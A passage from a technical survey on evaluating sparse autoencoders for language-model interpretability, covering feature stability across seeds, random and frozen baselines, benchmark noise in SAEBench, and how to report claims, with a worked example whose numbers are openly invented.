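$$h - \hat h + \hat g \approx g .$$

Grouping these vectors into clusters partly recovered the 20 true directions. The method requires knowing how many directions there are, and putting the recovered directions into the SAE did not improve its explained variance. But the partial recovery shows that SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different features even when the data contain definite features, unlike data whose concepts fill a circle evenly.

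### A dictionary of features that recur

Features that recur can also be used to build a new SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the features with the lowest rates did worse than one given the same brief training from random weights.

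On four benchmarks, the pooled SAE was slightly better at sparse probing (0.673 against 0.656) and automatic interpretation (0.850 against 0.818), and slightly worse at removing spurious correlations and at Targeted Probe Perturbation. The difference on Targeted Probe Perturbation (0.090 against 0.107) is small compared with the noise Chanin measured in that test.

A sparse autoencoder can therefore have both good reconstruction and stable features, but this method takes several training runs. Within a single run, a higher k improved reconstruction but also raised the share of unstable features, from 5.3% at k = 32 to 11.8% at k = 80. A larger k probably gives training more ways to divide up the same region. Some of the pooled features also became less reproducible during the short further training, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction.

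### In what sense the features are arbitrary

The exact direction of an unstable feature depends on the random seed used in training. Someone who says, based on one SAE, that GPT-2 has a feature for words starting with "Tor" may be describing an accident of training. Their description of when the feature is active can still be accurate, as it was for some of the interpretable features that Paulo and Belrose found in only one run.

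Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs yield two different candidate mechanisms, "they surely cannot both be correct". That is true if each dictionary is supposed to list the features the model itself uses. But two bases can both describe a region correctly, just as distances north and east or distances along two diagonals can both give a position in a field. A claim about the region is then safer than a claim about one of its features. An evaluator can check such a claim, because if removing the region spanned by run A's unstable features changes the model's answers, removing the region spanned by run B's should change them similarly.

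It is less clear whether the activations lack preferred directions or the basis is arbitrary only for TopK SAEs. On the same GPT-2 layer, with about as many active features, only 0.3% of features were unstable in ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. If the activations had no preferred directions, as in an evenly filled circle, an L1 penalty would not make different runs learn the same features. So either the activations have preferred directions that TopK SAEs do not recover, or the ReLU SAEs represent little of the ambiguous region. The second explanation is possible because the ReLU SAEs explain about six percentage points less variance. Measuring their error in the region where TopK's unstable features lie would help to decide between the two.

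In the ICML version of their paper, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter". This makes sense for making claims about individual features. But someone checking whether an SAE has missed anything would do better to keep the unstable features and study them as a group, because discarding them would also discard whatever the model represents in the region they share.

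## When recurring or high-scoring features still mislead

Two training runs can learn the same features because they share a starting point, a restrictive design or a mistake, so higher stability doesn't always mean better features. Other scores can mislead too. Sparse autoencoders whose decoder directions stay close to random values do nearly as well as ordinary ones on several standard tests, and two popular benchmark scores can fall during training.

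### When runs start from the same place

*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) found positive results when it studied neighbouring layers in Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose say these results probably depend on Gemma Scope's shared seed.

A shared seed can have this effect because training may not move the features' directions far from where they started. Korznikov and colleagues tracked a JumpReLU SAE and found that most of its decoder directions had barely moved after 5% of training, even though explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. After 10% of training, the cosine similarities between the directions and their starting points were still concentrated near 0.8.

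Suppose two SAEs each have a feature that starts from the same direction. The two features turn in unrelated ways during training, and each ends with a cosine similarity of $c$ to the starting direction. Their similarity to each other is then about $c^2$. For $c = 0.85$ this is 0.72, which counts as a match at the usual threshold, even though the two SAEs learned nothing in common.

Matching indices, as in Ghosh and colleagues' examples, reveal this artefact. With different seeds, a one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries should contain only about one same-index pair on average, regardless of dictionary size.

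### Less to learn, and errors that every run repeats

Small dictionaries tend to have a larger share of recurring features, probably because they have room only for the most common ones. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs for a Gemini embedding model with different seeds. With 512 features, 91.8% had a match in the other run. The share fell to 87.0% with 4,096 features and 54.5% with 32,768 (and twice as many active features), but the number of matched features rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. Shrinking the dictionary to improve the percentage would lose most of the recurring features.

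Retraining with a different seed also reveals only mistakes that depend on the seed. If L0 is too low, for example, the best available dictionary mixes correlated features, and every run may learn the same mixtures. Feature absorption can also recur across runs, because it leaves one fewer feature active whatever the seed.

### Four methods for making features recur

Delisle and Tan's L1 penalty and the pooled dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues both raised stability while reducing reconstruction quality only slightly. Four other methods change how a single SAE learns.

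*Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In the plane with true features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), this would exclude the rival pair at −60 and 100 degrees, because all activations, and therefore their averages, lie in the first quadrant. But if the two features always fired together, with neither more than twice as strong as the other, every average would lie between the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the constraint would exclude the true directions too.

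In tests on four vision models, small changes to the training data could greatly change an ordinary SAE's dictionary. Traditional dictionary learning methods were more stable but reconstructed the data worse. *Archetypal SAE* reports that its constraint, which works with existing designs such as TopK, reduces the instability. Brzozowski and Chung object that every run starts from the same cluster centres. This makes it hard to tell how much of the agreement between runs comes from learning.

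Jedryszek and Crook found that a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M increased the share of features that recurred across three seeds. The penalty also roughly doubled the success rate of steering, in which a researcher adds a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. The average score for automated descriptions of the features hardly changed. On the MNIST digits, the penalty increased stability most when the encoder and decoder started from the same weights and every decoder direction had length 1.

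Some of the gain on MNIST could come from shrinking weights that do nothing. The corner pixels of these images are nearly always black, so without a penalty, training leaves the encoder weights attached to them close to their random starting values. If such weights made up half of an encoder vector's squared length, two runs that agreed on everything else would have an encoder similarity of about 0.5. A penalty that shrank the unused weights to zero would raise this to 1 without changing what the features detect. The steering result is more convincing because steering uses the decoder direction, which unused encoder weights can't affect.

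Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control how often each feature is active. Their method, group bias adaptation, divides the features into groups with different target rates, for example from 10% of inputs down to 0.01%. It periodically lowers the bias of features that are active too often, making them harder to activate, and raises the bias of those that are hardly ever active. The idea is that a learned feature is most likely to settle on a true feature that occurs at about the same rate. They prove that a version with one group recovers every true feature in a simplified model of the data with random feature directions.

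Group bias adaptation can handle data that vary in sparsity. In one synthetic test with 128 true features, half of the samples had three active features and half had 20. Group bias adaptation recovered all the true features when its target rates covered a wide range, but only 3.9% when the rates were badly chosen. TopK recovered 98.4% with a limit of 20 active features per sample, but only 24.2% with a limit of 30.

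On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, its reconstruction was about as good as TopK's at equal sparsity, but the gain in stability was tiny. Only about 240 of its 66,000 features (0.37%) had a similarity above the strict threshold of 0.9 to some feature of another run, against about 210 (0.32%) for TopK. The difference was consistent across 15 pairs of runs. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than either by most measures, though they reconstructed worse.

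*Beyond SAEs* introduced the newest of the four, ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning), in October 2026. ConSDL finds the feature values for each activation through a series of small corrections rather than with an encoder, and an L1 penalty keeps most of the values at zero. It then refits the nonzero values without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage the penalty caused, and updates the dictionary. An extra loss term penalizes features that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

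This last term matters because copies of a feature can inflate stability. Suppose each of two runs has four features and only feature A appears in both, so that 25% of features match. If three of the four features in each run were copies of A, 75% would match, but the runs would still share only one distinct feature. *Beyond SAEs* gives a real example from the vision model CLIP. Without the term, ConSDL had an average similarity of 0.85 between runs, but 5,564 of its 12,288 directions were near-copies of others. With the term, the dictionary was better because it had only one near-copy, even though its similarity was lower, at 0.78.

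ConSDL was compared with other designs on two vision models, GPT-2, and Pythia-160M, at several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Its average similarity between runs was 0.84 after one-to-one pairing, and the values of paired features correlated at 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best design on each measure. ConSDL therefore mainly improves how well runs agree on when features are active. Its reconstruction was similar to the other designs', but training took more computation, and nobody has yet shown that the gain holds for models with billions of parameters.

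ConSDL also recovered nearly all the true features in 16 kinds of synthetic data. Across all designs and datasets, similarity between runs correlated at 0.90 with the recovery of true directions. This is encouraging, but easy data raise both numbers for every design, so some of the correlation is expected when easy and hard datasets are combined. It would be more informative to know whether the more stable designs also recover more features within each dataset.

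### How to tell whether a gain is real

A method that claims better stability should pass a few checks beyond the usual match score:

- The runs differ in everything random, including any cluster centres from which they start, and their similarity before training is at chance level.
- The comparison uses the same L0, dictionary size and amount of training, and counts the live, distinct features that recur as well as their percentage.
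- Agreement drops when the method trains on structureless data, such as random vectors with the same covariance as the activations. If runs still agree far more than chance, the method itself probably produces the agreement.
- The additional recurring features are good for something. Adding them to an ordinary SAE might lower its error on new text, or steering with them might work better.

### High scores from nearly random directions

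Korznikov and colleagues tested whether standard scores require an SAE to learn its features at all. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder baseline, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the frozen encoder baseline, the encoder's directions stay random. The SAE learns only the threshold at which each feature becomes active and the decoder.
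- In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. The probing score measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept, such as a language or a profession, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing test, RAVEL, measures whether one fact about a subject can be changed without changing the others. For example, a successful edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the city's language as French.

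| Version | Explained variance, Gemma | Probing, Gemma | Editing, Gemma | Explained variance, Llama | Probing, Llama | Editing, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 | 80.5% | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 | 69.9% | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 | 42.6% | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 | 42.4% | 0.713 | 0.492 |

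The soft-frozen SAE comes close to the fully trained one on most measures, and on Gemma it works equally well for editing facts. The fully frozen versions reconstruct far worse and usually score lower on the other tests too, although the frozen-decoder version does better than the soft-frozen one at probing on Gemma.

On automated descriptions of 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Still, some features of these constrained SAEs had clear meanings, such as words for kindness or expressions about deadlines.

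The claim in the paper's summary that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" is too strong. The summary quotes 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but the probing baseline used the frozen decoder and the editing baseline used the soft-frozen one. Across layers, models and designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds per version, real differences might also have gone undetected in the remaining comparisons.

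The editing scores on Llama hardly distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit with no effect gets about 0.5. One frozen JumpReLU SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance on probing, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with about 0.53 for the fully trained SAEs.

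The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point is 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction. If the perpendicular direction points along a true feature, the learned direction has a similarity of 0.6 to that feature, while the best of Gemma's 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.1. The encoder can also learn when each feature should be active. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability of about 10^-316 that any soft-frozen direction could line up exactly with a given true feature, but this does not rule out partial alignment.

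They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lets a decoder direction reach a similarity of only about 0.3 to a feature at right angles to its starting direction. Explained variance fell from 78.5% to 69.1%, while the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Good scores on these two tests therefore don't require accurate decoder directions.

### Would a stability test expose the frozen SAEs?

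Fully frozen decoders from different seeds should match only at chance, because their directions are drawn independently at random and training never changes them. If the directions were drawn evenly from the whole space, the best match for a Gemma feature would average about 0.1, and no feature would come near the 0.7 threshold. Decoders with the same seed would match perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues did not measure either case. Their appendices show how much the benchmark scores vary between seeds, but not how similar the dictionaries are.

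For the frozen decoder in the table, the chance level could be much higher than 0.1, because its random directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. Suppose one direction holds 78% of the variance, as Delisle and Tan found for Gemma-2-2B. Most random draws would then lie close to that direction or its opposite, and nearly 60% of them would have a match at 0.7 in a second, unrelated dictionary. An evaluator who didn't compute the chance level from similar draws would conclude that random features were stable.

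Soft-frozen decoders would probably fail the test even if they had learned something real. If two runs turned unrelated starting directions as far as the limit allows towards the same feature, the resulting directions would have a similarity of only 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). Frozen encoders would fail Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which also compares encoder weights.

### High scores from a random language model

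Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model and trained the SAE normally. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token. They also tested Pythia's original weights from before training, and a control that fed the trained model a new random vector in place of each token's embedding.

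In many settings, SAEs had similar reconstruction and description scores on the random and trained models. The control's description scores were close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was clearer in small models such as Pythia-70M. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, in which description scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

A random network can still pass on structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions $f_j$ with strengths $a_j$. Multiplying it by any matrix $W$, trained or random, gives

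$$W\sum_j a_j f_j = \sum_j a_j\,(W f_j),$$

which is a sparse sum with the same strengths and new directions. An SAE could find these directions correctly and still reveal nothing that the model had learned. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks with such functions also produce outputs with sparse structure, sometimes more than their inputs had.

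Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained models from the random ones, the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens. A feature active only on "lion" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract properties. In random models it mostly stayed low, because their features were active on only one or a few tokens. But high entropy alone does not show that features are abstract, since the control with random embeddings had the highest entropy of all.

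Stability might also distinguish SAEs trained on random models from those trained on trained models, as it did for the random GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues tested. If this holds for other models, checking both scores would identify SAEs whose features neither depend on the model's training nor recur with a new seed.

### Which benchmark scores to trust

In May 2026, Chanin audited the main tests in SAEBench. Besides probing, automated descriptions and RAVEL, these include two tests that remove features and measure the effect on a classifier:

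- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example with only male doctors. It removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the features most important for recognising one class, such as one profession, and measures whether this harms the classifier for that class more than those for other classes.

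The audit first ran each test five times on the same SAE, varying the test's random choices. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two single scores must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The factor is $2.78 \times \sqrt{2}$, where 2.78 accounts for estimating $s$ from five runs and $\sqrt{2}$ for the noise in both scores.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data and correlated each test's scores with how well the SAEs recovered the true directions. The description and RAVEL tests could not be checked this way because they need real text or a real language model. As a further control, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each feature kept its activity but received another feature's direction.

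| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with recovery | Score, normal decoder | Score, shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.012 | 0.49 to 0.87 | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.008 | not tested | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.016 | not testable | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.004 | not testable | 0.697 | 0.290 |
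| SCR, 10 features | 0.031 | 0.65 | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 features | 0.039 | −0.03 | 0.046 | 0.004 |

The sae-probes test is a version of sparse probing with 113 tasks instead of five. The sparse probing correlations come from probes that use 16 features, and they depend on whether the concept corresponds to one true feature or a combination of several.

Shuffling the decoder ruins an SAE, but it leaves probing and description scores unchanged because they depend only on when features are active. Decoder-only stability scores such as PW-MCC and MMCS would not change either, since the dictionary still contains the same directions. An SAE could therefore have excellent probing, description and stability scores yet be useless for reconstruction or steering. Reconstruction error would reveal the problem, as would matching features by their encoder and decoder weights together.

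SAEs with random weights and a normal L0 scored about 0.74 on both probing tests and 0.69 on descriptions. A probing score of 0.80 is therefore only about 0.06 above the score for random weights, although it is 0.30 above 0.5.

SCR and TPP performed worst. With 10 features, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features, SCR's correlation with recovery was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. The result also depended heavily on the synthetic data. With 10 features, SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the dataset.

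TPP and SCR scores can also fall during training. Chanin tracked four SAEs over 1.5 billion training tokens. TPP scores fell for all four when the test removed 50 or more features, and SCR scores with 10 features fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either test, and also against RAVEL's two component scores because they are noisy, although RAVEL's combined score is much steadier.

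These findings weaken some of the benchmark results for methods that raise stability. Chen and colleagues report that their SAE ranks first on the part of RAVEL that measures whether other facts stay the same, with 0.779 against 0.778 for the runner-up. Chanin reran that test on a single SAE and found a standard deviation of 0.018, so the difference would have to be about 0.07 to be reliable.

Reconstruction metrics, both probing tests, automated descriptions and RAVEL's combined score remain usable. All of them improved during training, and sae-probes was the most reliable of those that don't measure reconstruction. But they work best for comparing SAEs that differ a lot. On synthetic data, probes that used 16 learned features to detect a single true feature were over 99% accurate for almost every SAE, even though feature recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When Chanin compared four similar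 Matryoshka SAEs on single-feature sparse probing, a different one scored highest with each of three training seeds. Repeating the test on one SAE doesn't remove this noise, so comparing similar designs requires several training runs of each.

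## Combining the evidence into a verdict

The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim being made about a sparse autoencoder. Low reconstruction error is enough to claim that it compresses activations well. To claim that a language model has a particular feature, the evaluator also needs to know that the feature recurs in other training runs and that changing it affects what the model does.

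### Four possible results

Reconstruction error is low if it is close to that of the best designs with the same L0, size and layer. Stability is high if most live features have a match in another run and the average similarity is far above chance. Neither criterion has a fixed cut-off.

| Result | Likely causes | What one can claim | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low error, high stability | The data favour one dictionary, or the runs share a starting point or a mistake | The features recur under this training procedure and are good candidates for features of the model | Change the order and sample of the text, compare activity on new text, and intervene on the features |
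| Low error, low stability | Several dictionaries fit equally well, training was too short, or the dictionaries contain spare copies | The SAE compresses the activations well, and some of its features may be useful for a task | Train for longer, then test whether the unmatched features of each run cover the same region |
| High error, high stability | The dictionary is too small, L0 is too low, or the L1 penalty is too strong | The recurring features may be real, but a missing feature means little | Increase the size or L0 and see whether the same features are still there |
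| High error, low stability | Many features are dead, training was too short, or the activations are not sparse sums of directions | Nothing about individual features | Count the live features and fix the training before testing anything else |

The third result is easy to mistake for success when judging by stability alone. Delisle and Tan's strongly penalised SAE for Pythia-1.4B, for example, was very stable but reconstructed badly.

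### What each claim needs

One seed is enough to support the claim that an SAE compresses activations, provided that its error is low and it raises the model's loss only slightly, both measured on the kind of text it will be used for. Even a short training run may be enough. One ReLU SAE trained by Ghosh and colleagues scored 0.657 on RAVEL, the fact-editing test, after 5 million tokens and 0.641 after 500 million. Its score on probing with a single feature rose from 0.756 to 0.805. Ghosh and colleagues recommend choosing the amount of training to suit the intended use, and checking reproducibility whenever researchers study individual features.

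*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) shows how a convincing feature can mislead. GPT-2 small was given 300 sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient, and it failed on 61. Of the 24,576 features in a public SAE, feature 17,491 was the most strongly associated with failure. Its published description was about cryptographic keys, but it was active almost only when the object being given was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object and on only 19 of the other 255.

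When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed a cryptography feature that seemed to be confusing the model, accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of rising. They repeated the analysis on five samples of prompts, and the feature ranked first in only one. They used the same SAE each time, so this did not test the effect of retraining. Several features were nearly tied, and a slightly different set of prompts was enough to change which one ranked first.

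A claim about a specific feature therefore needs an intervention as well as a match in other runs, because a feature can have the correct direction and still have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that 9% of the recovered features in an excellent SAE had no causal effect, including some with a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1. In a degraded SAE, up to 77% had no effect.

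**Using a feature in a monitor.** A monitor needs a test on fresh data from the setting where it will run, and a comparison with simpler methods. Feature 17,491 predicted GPT-2's failures with an AUROC of 0.839, so a randomly chosen failure had an 83.9% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen success. A rule that only searched the prompt for "the keys" would have done almost as well (0.838). A classifier on the raw activations scored 0.929, about the same as one that used the SAE's 100 most relevant features (0.927).

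The claim that an SAE lists all of a model's features is the most demanding, because features can recur and still form an incomplete list. Of the 4,096 features in one of Peng and colleagues' Gemini SAEs, 87.0% recurred with another seed, but only 72.6% had a match in every larger dictionary (72.7% for the other seed). Song and colleagues warn that rare features, such as those for minority groups or low-resource languages, may be less consistent, and that researchers may therefore overlook them. Nobody has yet shown that an SAE lists all the features of a language model.

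Comparing SAE designs requires training each design with several seeds at several values of L0. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the ranking of designs varies with the metric and that studies use different models and baselines, so it advises treating published rankings as references rather than rules.

Claims about averages can hold even when individual features don't recur. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared SAEs trained on language models before and after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. Fewer than 4% of features had a match between seeds, but this share changed very consistently with pruning. In Gemma 3, for example, it fell from 2.7% to 2.1% as one method removed 60% of the weights. In most conditions, pairs of seeds differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. The paper describes such low match rates as normal for large TopK dictionaries. However,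 other teams have found far higher rates in similar or larger dictionaries, so these SAEs may have been trained too briefly.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a team wants to choose between two SAE designs, A and B, for a layer with 768 dimensions. It trains each design on three seeds, with 16,384 features and an L0 of 64. All the numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that their TopK SAEs reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than ReLU SAEs but had fewer stable features.

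| Measure | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, three runs | 89.7%, 89.8%, 89.9% | 87.4%, 87.6%, 87.8% |
| Average rise in the model's loss | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| MMCS of live features, three pairs of runs | 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 | 0.78, 0.79, 0.80 |
| Live features in run 1 | 16,000 | 15,000 |
| Matched in both other runs | 6,400 | 9,900 |
| Matched in one other run | 3,200 | 2,400 |
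| Matched in neither | 6,400 | 2,700 |

For a fair comparison, the team first confirms that both designs have the same L0, dictionary size, text and training length. Doubling the training length raises A's average MMCS by less than MMCS varies between pairs of A's runs, so short training probably doesn't explain A's lower stability.

A reconstructs better by 2.2 percentage points. Runs of the same design differ by at most 0.4 points, so the team can treat A's advantage as real for this layer and text.

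For stability, the team measures a chance level of 0.14 and rescales the average MMCS accordingly:

$$\frac{0.61-0.14}{1-0.14} = 0.55 \;\text{ for A}, \qquad \frac{0.79-0.14}{1-0.14} = 0.76 \;\text{ for B}.$$

On average, 50% of A's live features have a match in a given other run. The team counts each of the 6,400 features with two matches as one and each of the 3,200 with one match as a half, then divides the total by the 16,000 live features. The same calculation for B gives 74%. B also has more recurring features, about 11,100 to A's 8,000, so its higher percentage doesn't come from having fewer live features.

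The team then labels individual features. Three features from A's first run look like this:

| Feature in run 1 of A | Best similarity in run 2 | Best similarity in run 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of" in medical text | 0.91 | 0.88 | Matched in 2 of 2 |
| Dates in contracts | 0.74 | 0.67 | Matched in 1 of 2 |
| Words beginning with "Cal" | 0.34 | 0.29 | Matched in 0 of 2 |

Two matches out of two are weak evidence about a single feature, but the rest of the dictionary provides more information. Of the 8,000 features of A that had a match in one particular run, 6,400 (80%) also had a match in the other. The team can expect at least 80% of these twice-matched features to recur in a fourth run, because matching twice selects for features that reappear often. The corresponding figure for B is 89% (9,900 of 11,100).

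This estimate applies to the group as a whole, and the team can't tell which features are the exceptions. The contract feature also shows why the report should include the similarities themselves. Its two values, 0.74 and 0.67, are just above and just below the threshold, and both would have passed a threshold of 0.65.

The written verdict might read:

Design A reconstructs this layer's activations better than design B, explaining 89.8% of the variance against 87.6%. B's features recur more often, in 74% of comparisons against 50%. We recommend A for compressing activations and B for describing individual features. In A, the "no evidence of" feature had a match in both other runs, so we consider it a candidate feature of the model. The contract feature's status is undecided. We describe the "Cal" feature only as a part of run 1. We have not tested whether these features affect the model's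 answers, and all six runs used the same text.

### Why a combined score would mislead

Averaging explained variance and rescaled stability would give 0.72 for A and 0.82 for B, but there is no reason to weight the two equally, since someone compressing activations may not care about stability at all.

A combined score can also be high for useless SAEs. Two of Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-decoder SAEs for Gemma, trained from the same seed, would have a stability of 1 and an explained variance of 57%. Their average would be 0.79, higher than A's score, even though their decoder directions were never trained.

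The team also can't tell from a low average whether to enlarge the dictionary or look for a better training method. If the team has to pick one design, it can set a minimum for one measure and rank the designs by the other. For example, it could require at least 85% explained variance and then choose the design with the most recurring features, which would be B.

### When only one dictionary exists

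Many researchers use SAEs that someone else trained, and often don't have the resources to train another. They should first check whether the release includes other seeds. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. For four layers of each model, the collection includes additional seeds for only one combination of dictionary size and L0. Those seeds are enough for a retraining test in those settings, but researchers have to run it themselves. The paper evaluates reconstruction, the rise in loss, how often features are active and how well descriptions predict their activity, but not agreement between seeds.

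The collection also contains pairs of SAEs that look like independent runs but aren't. McDougall and colleagues made each SAE for a chat model by training the SAE for the corresponding base model a little further. A feature that appears in both may simply have survived the extra training. The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* recommends dictionaries of 64,000 or 256,000 features with a medium L0 for most uses, and gives no advice about seeds.

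*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, and its table of released SAEs lists no additional seeds. But for five of the models, each layer has two SAEs of the same size, one with 50 active features and one with 100. A feature that appears in both is less likely to be an accident of one run, as long as the two SAEs started from different weights. If many matching features have the same index, the SAEs probably started from the same weights. A feature that appears in only one SAE may be missing from the other because the number of active features differs.

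### Predicting stability from one run

In November 2026, Lim and colleagues tested whether measurements on a single SAE can predict which of its features would recur in other runs. They used their TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, with three seeds at each of three values of k. A feature counted as stable if it had a match in both other runs, and as unstable if it had a match in neither. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Dead features, which made up 69% of the dictionary at k = 256, explain part of the drop, but even among the live features only about 16% were stable.

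They then trained a simple classifier on six statistics of each feature:

- how often it is active
- its average value when active
- its neighbour crowding, which is its average cosine similarity to the ten nearest features in the same dictionary
- how much the reconstruction error rises without it
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder bias

At k = 64, the classifier ranked stable features above unstable ones with an AUROC of 0.869 (guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1). Neighbour crowding was the best single predictor (0.816), followed by the rise in reconstruction error (0.802). Frequency alone reached only 0.610, and leaving it out of the full classifier made no difference.

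Lim and colleagues were surprised that crowded features were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected every run to find the isolated features and each run to divide up crowded regions differently. One explanation they suggest is that crowded regions contain important concepts to which every run devotes many features.

An AUROC of 0.869 is useful for choosing features to study, but less useful for ruling them out. About 76% of the labelled features were stable. Suppose the scores of stable and unstable features follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the evaluator sets a cut-off that classifies 79% of each group correctly. Out of 100 features, the classifier would call 65 stable, and about 60 of those would be stable. It would call the other 35 unstable, but about 16 of those would actually be stable. Real results would be less clear-cut, because the test left out features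 that had a match in only one of the two other runs.

The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, with an AUROC of 0.846 for Pythia-160M and 0.819 for Pythia-410M. On GPT-2 it first scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. The rise in reconstruction error varies 142 times as much between features in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M, so this statistic outweighed the others. After Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics using GPT-2's own averages and spreads, the AUROC rose to 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2 directly. Rescaling doesn't require a second GPT-2 run, so someone with a single dictionary can do it.

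Training length matters too. A classifier that learned from SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on SAEs trained on 1 billion. Lim and colleagues tested only TopK SAEs, at one layer of each model, and used the same data order in every run. Getting the labels also requires training SAEs from several seeds at least once.

For a single dictionary, a fair label is therefore "predicted to recur", not "stable". The evaluator should say which SAEs the classifier was trained on, and apply any description of a feature only to the SAE that contains it.

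### Does a useful feature need a second seed?

Some researchers would object that much of this is unnecessary. If a feature passes a test on held-out data, it works, whether or not another training run would have found it. The SAE's weights don't change after training, so the feature will keep doing the same thing.

For claims about performance, this objection is right. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and suppressing one highly active feature, number 6159, removed the Chinese text. Someone who only wants to stop the language mixing needs to show only that suppressing the feature works on many new prompts without harming the answers.

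Song and colleagues also accept that one-off applied work can do without a second seed, but they want researchers to list the missing measurement as a limitation.

But people usually make claims that go beyond performance. *Qwen-Scope* also explains the failure by saying that the model had entered an internal direction associated with generating Chinese. This is a claim about the model, but another SAE might divide the same behaviour among several features or combine it with something else. Song and colleagues argue that claims about causes or safety need measured stability, and that circuits built from features are hard to trust if the features change from run to run. For a claim that names feature 6159 as part of the model, checking for the feature in an SAE trained with a second seed is a reasonable minimum.

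A team that plans to train a new SAE for every new version of its model also needs to train with more than one seed, even if it cares only about performance. In that case it should compare how well the best feature from each run does the task, and those features don't have to match.

The held-out test also has to use different prompts from the ones used to choose the feature. Someone who tries thousands of features on one set of prompts and reports the best score from that set will usually overstate how well the chosen feature works.

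### What to report, and what it costs

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* argues that benchmarks should report four things together: reconstruction, decoder matching relative to chance, agreement in activity on held-out data, and a check against known features or a practical task. A short report for a single project could contain:

1. The claim, and the model, layer and kind of text it covers.
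2. Explained variance, L0, and the model's loss with and without the SAE, all on the same tokens.
3. The number of training runs, their length, and everything that differed between them.
4. The number and share of live features with a match, the matching rule, and the chance level.
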